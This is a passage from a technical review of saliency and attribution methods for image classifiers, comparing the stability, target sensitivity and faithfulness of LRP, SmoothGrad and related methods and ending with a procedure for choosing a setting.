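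Changing only the rule in the dense layers made the maps much more class-specific on every network. Stability barely fell on four of them and improved on both EfficientNets. Switching the convolutions from z⁺ to αβ looks more like a trade-off, because it made the maps less stable on every network but more class-specific on four. On VGG-16, however, it also made them less class-specific.

The results were less favourable on Pascal VOC, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object. On VGG-16, changing the rule in the dense layers again lowered the similarity between classes, from 1.00 to 0.49, but average sensitivity rose from 0.20 to 0.51. The same conflict appeared on all seven networks tested on this dataset.

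The cause is unclear. The two LRP versions that use the ε-rule differed in average sensitivity on ImageNet but were nearly the same on VOC (0.51 and 0.53 on VGG-16), which suggests a shared source of instability. The target logits may have changed more under perturbation, which would affect the ε-rule but hardly affect a map that is the same for every class.

Noise can also create the appearance of a trade-off. Suppose that a share $\nu$ of each map's squared length is independent noise, and that the steady parts of the maps for two classes have a cosine similarity of $\rho$. The similarities that one measures are then approximately

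$$\text{between classes: } \rho\,(1 - \nu), \qquad \text{between neighbouring inputs: } 1 - \nu .$$

Two methods can both have $\rho = 0.6$ while one has 40% noise and the other has 10%. The noisier method then has a similarity of 0.36 between classes and 0.60 between inputs, compared with 0.54 and 0.90 for the cleaner one. The noisier method looks more target-sensitive and less stable, although the steady parts of its maps are no more class-specific. Dividing the similarity between classes by the similarity between inputs gives 0.6 for both methods.

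In the version with z⁺ and ε, merging the batch-normalisation layers of DenseNet-121 lowered average sensitivity from 0.63 to 0.19 but raised the similarity between classes from 0.39 to 0.48. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the similarity rose because the maps focused more on the object, and they advise caution in interpreting random-logit scores. A reduction in noise would also explain both changes.

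Comparisons across a wider range of methods don't support a general trade-off. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) compares explanations of networks that infer the decade from a temperature map. Integrated gradients and LRP were stable and faithful but did poorly on a group of randomisation tests. The gradient and SmoothGrad were about as stable and did better on those tests, but were less faithful. One likely reason for the difference in test results is that integrated gradients and the basic LRP rule multiply by the input, which is the same for every class. The tests combined switching the target with randomising the weights, so they don't measure target sensitivity alone.

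Among the six methods that Li and colleagues scored (see the section on target sensitivity), the more stable ones tended to be more target-sensitive, the opposite of what a trade-off would produce. The rankings by max-sensitivity and by the correlation between classes had a rank correlation of 0.71, with Guided Backpropagation the clear exception. Six methods are too few for a firm conclusion, and the three best on both criteria produce coarse maps, which may account for much of their stability.

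LATEC, a 2024 benchmark, is much larger but cannot settle the question because none of its measures involves switching the target. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues used it to compare 17 methods on 20 measures of faithfulness, stability and complexity.

LATEC does show that the stability half of such a comparison is uncertain. For each of nine combinations of image data set and network, Klein and colleagues tested whether six stability measures agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. The measures did so in five of the nine combinations for the gradient, three for LRP and one for integrated gradients. With six measures, the test can miss moderate agreement, but comparing methods on a single measure is clearly risky. In a separate check, Klein and colleagues found that SmoothGrad did not substantially improve stability or faithfulness,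 whereas several studies described earlier found that it did.

A better test would score LRP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the same images and networks. It would need images with known evidence for each class, so that an explanation earns more credit for shifting toward the new target's evidence than for changing in other ways. It would also need to correct for noise. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that stable methods are generally less target-sensitive remains unsupported.

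### Stability against faithfulness

Researchers have studied the conflict between stability and faithfulness more thoroughly. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that a trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and reported supporting experiments with six explanation methods on four types of network. They also proved that the stability of an explanation depends on that of the model, so a stable model automatically gives stable explanations. However, using adversarial training to get a stable model can greatly reduce its accuracy.

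The size and existence of this trade-off depend on how one defines faithfulness. If a faithful map is one that matches the gradient, the plain gradient is perfect by definition, and any smoothing that changes it makes the map less faithful. Yeh's infidelity instead measures how well a map predicts the effect of larger changes to the input.

The function $\max(0, x - 1)$ shows the difference. At $x = 1.2$, the gradient is 1, and SmoothGrad with $s = 0.5$ gives 0.66. Now move the input up or down by 0.5:

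| Map | Predicted changes | Actual changes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, 1 | +0.5, −0.5 | +0.5, −0.2 | 0.045 |
| SmoothGrad, 0.66 | +0.33, −0.33 | +0.5, −0.2 | 0.023 |

SmoothGrad matches the gradient less closely but halves the error for changes of this size. The relevant comparison depends on whether the user wants to know about tiny changes or larger ones.

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) make the choice explicit in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*. They choose the maps that minimise a weighted sum of losses, rather than adjusting an existing method. The losses are for faithfulness, stability, complexity and smoothness (giving similar scores to neighbouring features).

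Consider just faithfulness and stability, with two neighbouring inputs on either side of the kink. Their gradients are 0 and 1. If their maps are $a$ and $b$, one can minimise

$$\lambda_F\big[a^2 + (b - 1)^2\big] + \lambda_R\,(b - a)^2 .$$

The solution is symmetric around ½ and has

$$b - a = \frac{\lambda_F}{\lambda_F + 2\lambda_R}.$$

With no weight on stability, the maps are the gradients, 0 and 1. With equal weights they are ⅓ and ⅔, and both approach ½ as the weight on stability grows. The weights control the balance directly in this small problem. Tadesse and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's width doesn't give the same direct control, because changing it can shift faithfulness and stability in unexpected ways.

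They note that all four properties can reach their maximum together only if the function is linear. Linearity is not sufficient, however. The gradient map (3, −1) is perfectly faithful and stable on the linear model, but its two scores differ, so it would score lower on smoothness if the features counted as neighbours. They do not optimise for target sensitivity. In the simplified problem above, the solution depends linearly on the gradients, so weighting stability shrinks the difference between two classes only where that difference varies between inputs.

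Some methods become more stable by explaining something other than the original network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) that methods such as Grad-CAM get smoother maps by effectively replacing the model with a surrogate. They call the resulting distortion an "explanation gap" and measure it for several methods.

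Other experiments found more stability without a loss of faithfulness. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, averaged gradients over noisy copies of the network's weights as well as noisy inputs. On handwritten digits placed over photographs, they measured faithfulness as the correlation between the scores of removed pixels and the change in output:

| Method | Max-sensitivity | Faithfulness |
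|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.076 | 0.34 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.059 | 0.35 |
| Noise in the weights | 0.022 | 0.36 |
| Noise in both | 0.015 | 0.37 |

The faithfulness scores varied by about 0.15 between images, so the gains are small, but there is no sign of a trade-off. In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (2023), the gradient and integrated gradients were the most stable methods that didn't just return a trivial map, and they were also the most correct by most measures. A trade-off that is unavoidable under one definition of faithfulness may therefore not appear when real methods are compared under another.

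*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) uses similar terms for a different problem. It proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Stable" here means that the ranking stays the same when the model is retrained with another random seed, and "complete" means that it ranks every pair of features without ties.

The proof uses two features that carry nearly the same information. One trained model may rely more on the first, and an equally good model more on the second. For example, a lender's model might rely mostly on income after one training run and mostly on the ratio of debt to income after another. A ranking that puts one feature above the other can't be both faithful to each model and stable across them, so the only way to satisfy both criteria is to declare a tie.

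The theorem compares different models and concerns the overall importance of features. It does not apply to small changes to one trained model's input or to a change of target.

### Pixel-flipping and entropy

Many researchers choose settings using pixel-flipping or entropy, neither of which directly tests stability or target sensitivity. A map does well on pixel-flipping if the model's output falls quickly when pixels are removed in order from highest-scoring to lowest.

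On the linear model at (2, 1), the gradient-times-input map for A is (6, −1). Removing feature 1 first, by setting it to zero, changes the output from 5 to −1, and removing feature 2 then brings it to 0. In the opposite order, the output goes from 5 to 6 and then to 0, which gives a larger area. Ranking the features by the gradient map for B, (1, 2), gives this worse order.

Pixel-flipping could therefore help test target sensitivity. One could remove pixels in the order given by B's map while recording the output for A, and check that this works less well than using A's own map. Pixel-flipping normally tests one target at a time, so a method that gives every class the same map can still score well.

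Entropy, which rises as a map spreads its scores more widely, has the formula

$$H = -\sum_i r_i \ln r_i, \qquad r_i = \frac{|R_i|}{\sum_k |R_k|} .$$

The entropy is 0 if one feature has the whole score and $\ln d$ if all $d$ features have equal scores. Low entropy is meant to indicate a clear map with little noise, but a method that always highlights the same pixel has an entropy of 0 whatever the image or class.

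Entropy is unreliable even as a measure of noise. For a colour image with 150,528 values, a uniform map has an entropy of 11.92, while pure Gaussian noise has about 11.64 and so scores better, since lower entropy is better. Noise with a few very large values scores better still. Maeß and colleagues found that visibly noisy SmoothGrad maps, made with little smoothing, had low entropy for this reason. They still call entropy a fairly holistic measure of quality, which seems too generous for a measure computed from a single map.

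Both measures also work poorly when a class fills much of the image, as *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) shows with satellite photographs. In one example, removing the top 10% of pixels left the model's certainty about "agricultural land" at 0.98, because the remaining fields provided the same evidence. For a photograph of a forest, an entropy-related measure of concentration gave a better score to a map of one small patch than to a map that covered the trees.

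The best ImageNet settings from the two sweeps by Maeß and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | LRP, γ | SmoothGrad, $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| SSM | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Entropy | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The table is evidence that the measures differ in more than the weights they give to stability and target sensitivity. For LRP, the SSM selects less smoothing than pixel-flipping and entropy do, but for SmoothGrad it selects more. If each measure corresponded to a fixed point on a single scale from sensitive to stable, their order should be the same for both methods. The experiment used only one ImageNet network and 100 images, so the exact values may not generalise, but Maeß and colleagues also warn against drawing general conclusions from any one measure.

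### A procedure for choosing a setting

It is safer to measure the two criteria separately and combine them only at the end:

1. Choose the candidate settings and a set of test images, and use the same images, targets and random seeds for every setting.
2. Measure stability with the target fixed, and target sensitivity on images where the evidence for each class has a known position.
3. Plot one score against the other, and drop any setting that another setting beats on both.
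4. Drop settings that fail a check of faithfulness or do little better than chance at following the target.
5. Choose among the rest according to the use, then test the choice on new images.

The following five settings are invented for illustration. Instability is the median distance between unit-length maps under small noise, so lower is better. The target score is the share of two-object images on which the map moves to the correct object when the target switches, with 0.50 expected by chance. Faithfulness is the correlation between the total score of a group of pixels and the fall in the output when they are removed.

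| Invented setting | Instability | Target score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| R | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| S | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| T | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Setting Q is more stable than P and follows the target more often, which rules out P. None of the other settings is worse than another on both criteria. Setting T remains only because it is the most stable, and a constant map would always remain for the same reason. T's target score is practically at chance, so it fails the next step. S also fails, because its scores carry little information about what the output depends on.

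That leaves Q and R. Someone who wants to know why the model confuses two classes in a particular image should probably choose Q, because its explanations change more reliably with the target class. R is better for comparing explanations of the same class across similar images, such as successive video frames, because less of the change between explanations will come from the method.

User studies can also inform this choice. Tadesse and colleagues cite experiments in which people audited a model better with faithful explanations, but predicted its response to hypothetical changes better with stable ones.

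Dividing the target score by the instability would have given a single number for each setting, but T would have scored highest, with 5.1 against 1.5 for Q and 2.0 for R. A very stable method can score well on this ratio even with almost no target sensitivity.

Small differences should not determine the choice. If the target scores have a margin of error of 0.05, Q and P are effectively tied on that criterion, and P can be ruled out because it is much less stable. If Q and R were also within the margin on target score, R would be the natural choice for both uses.
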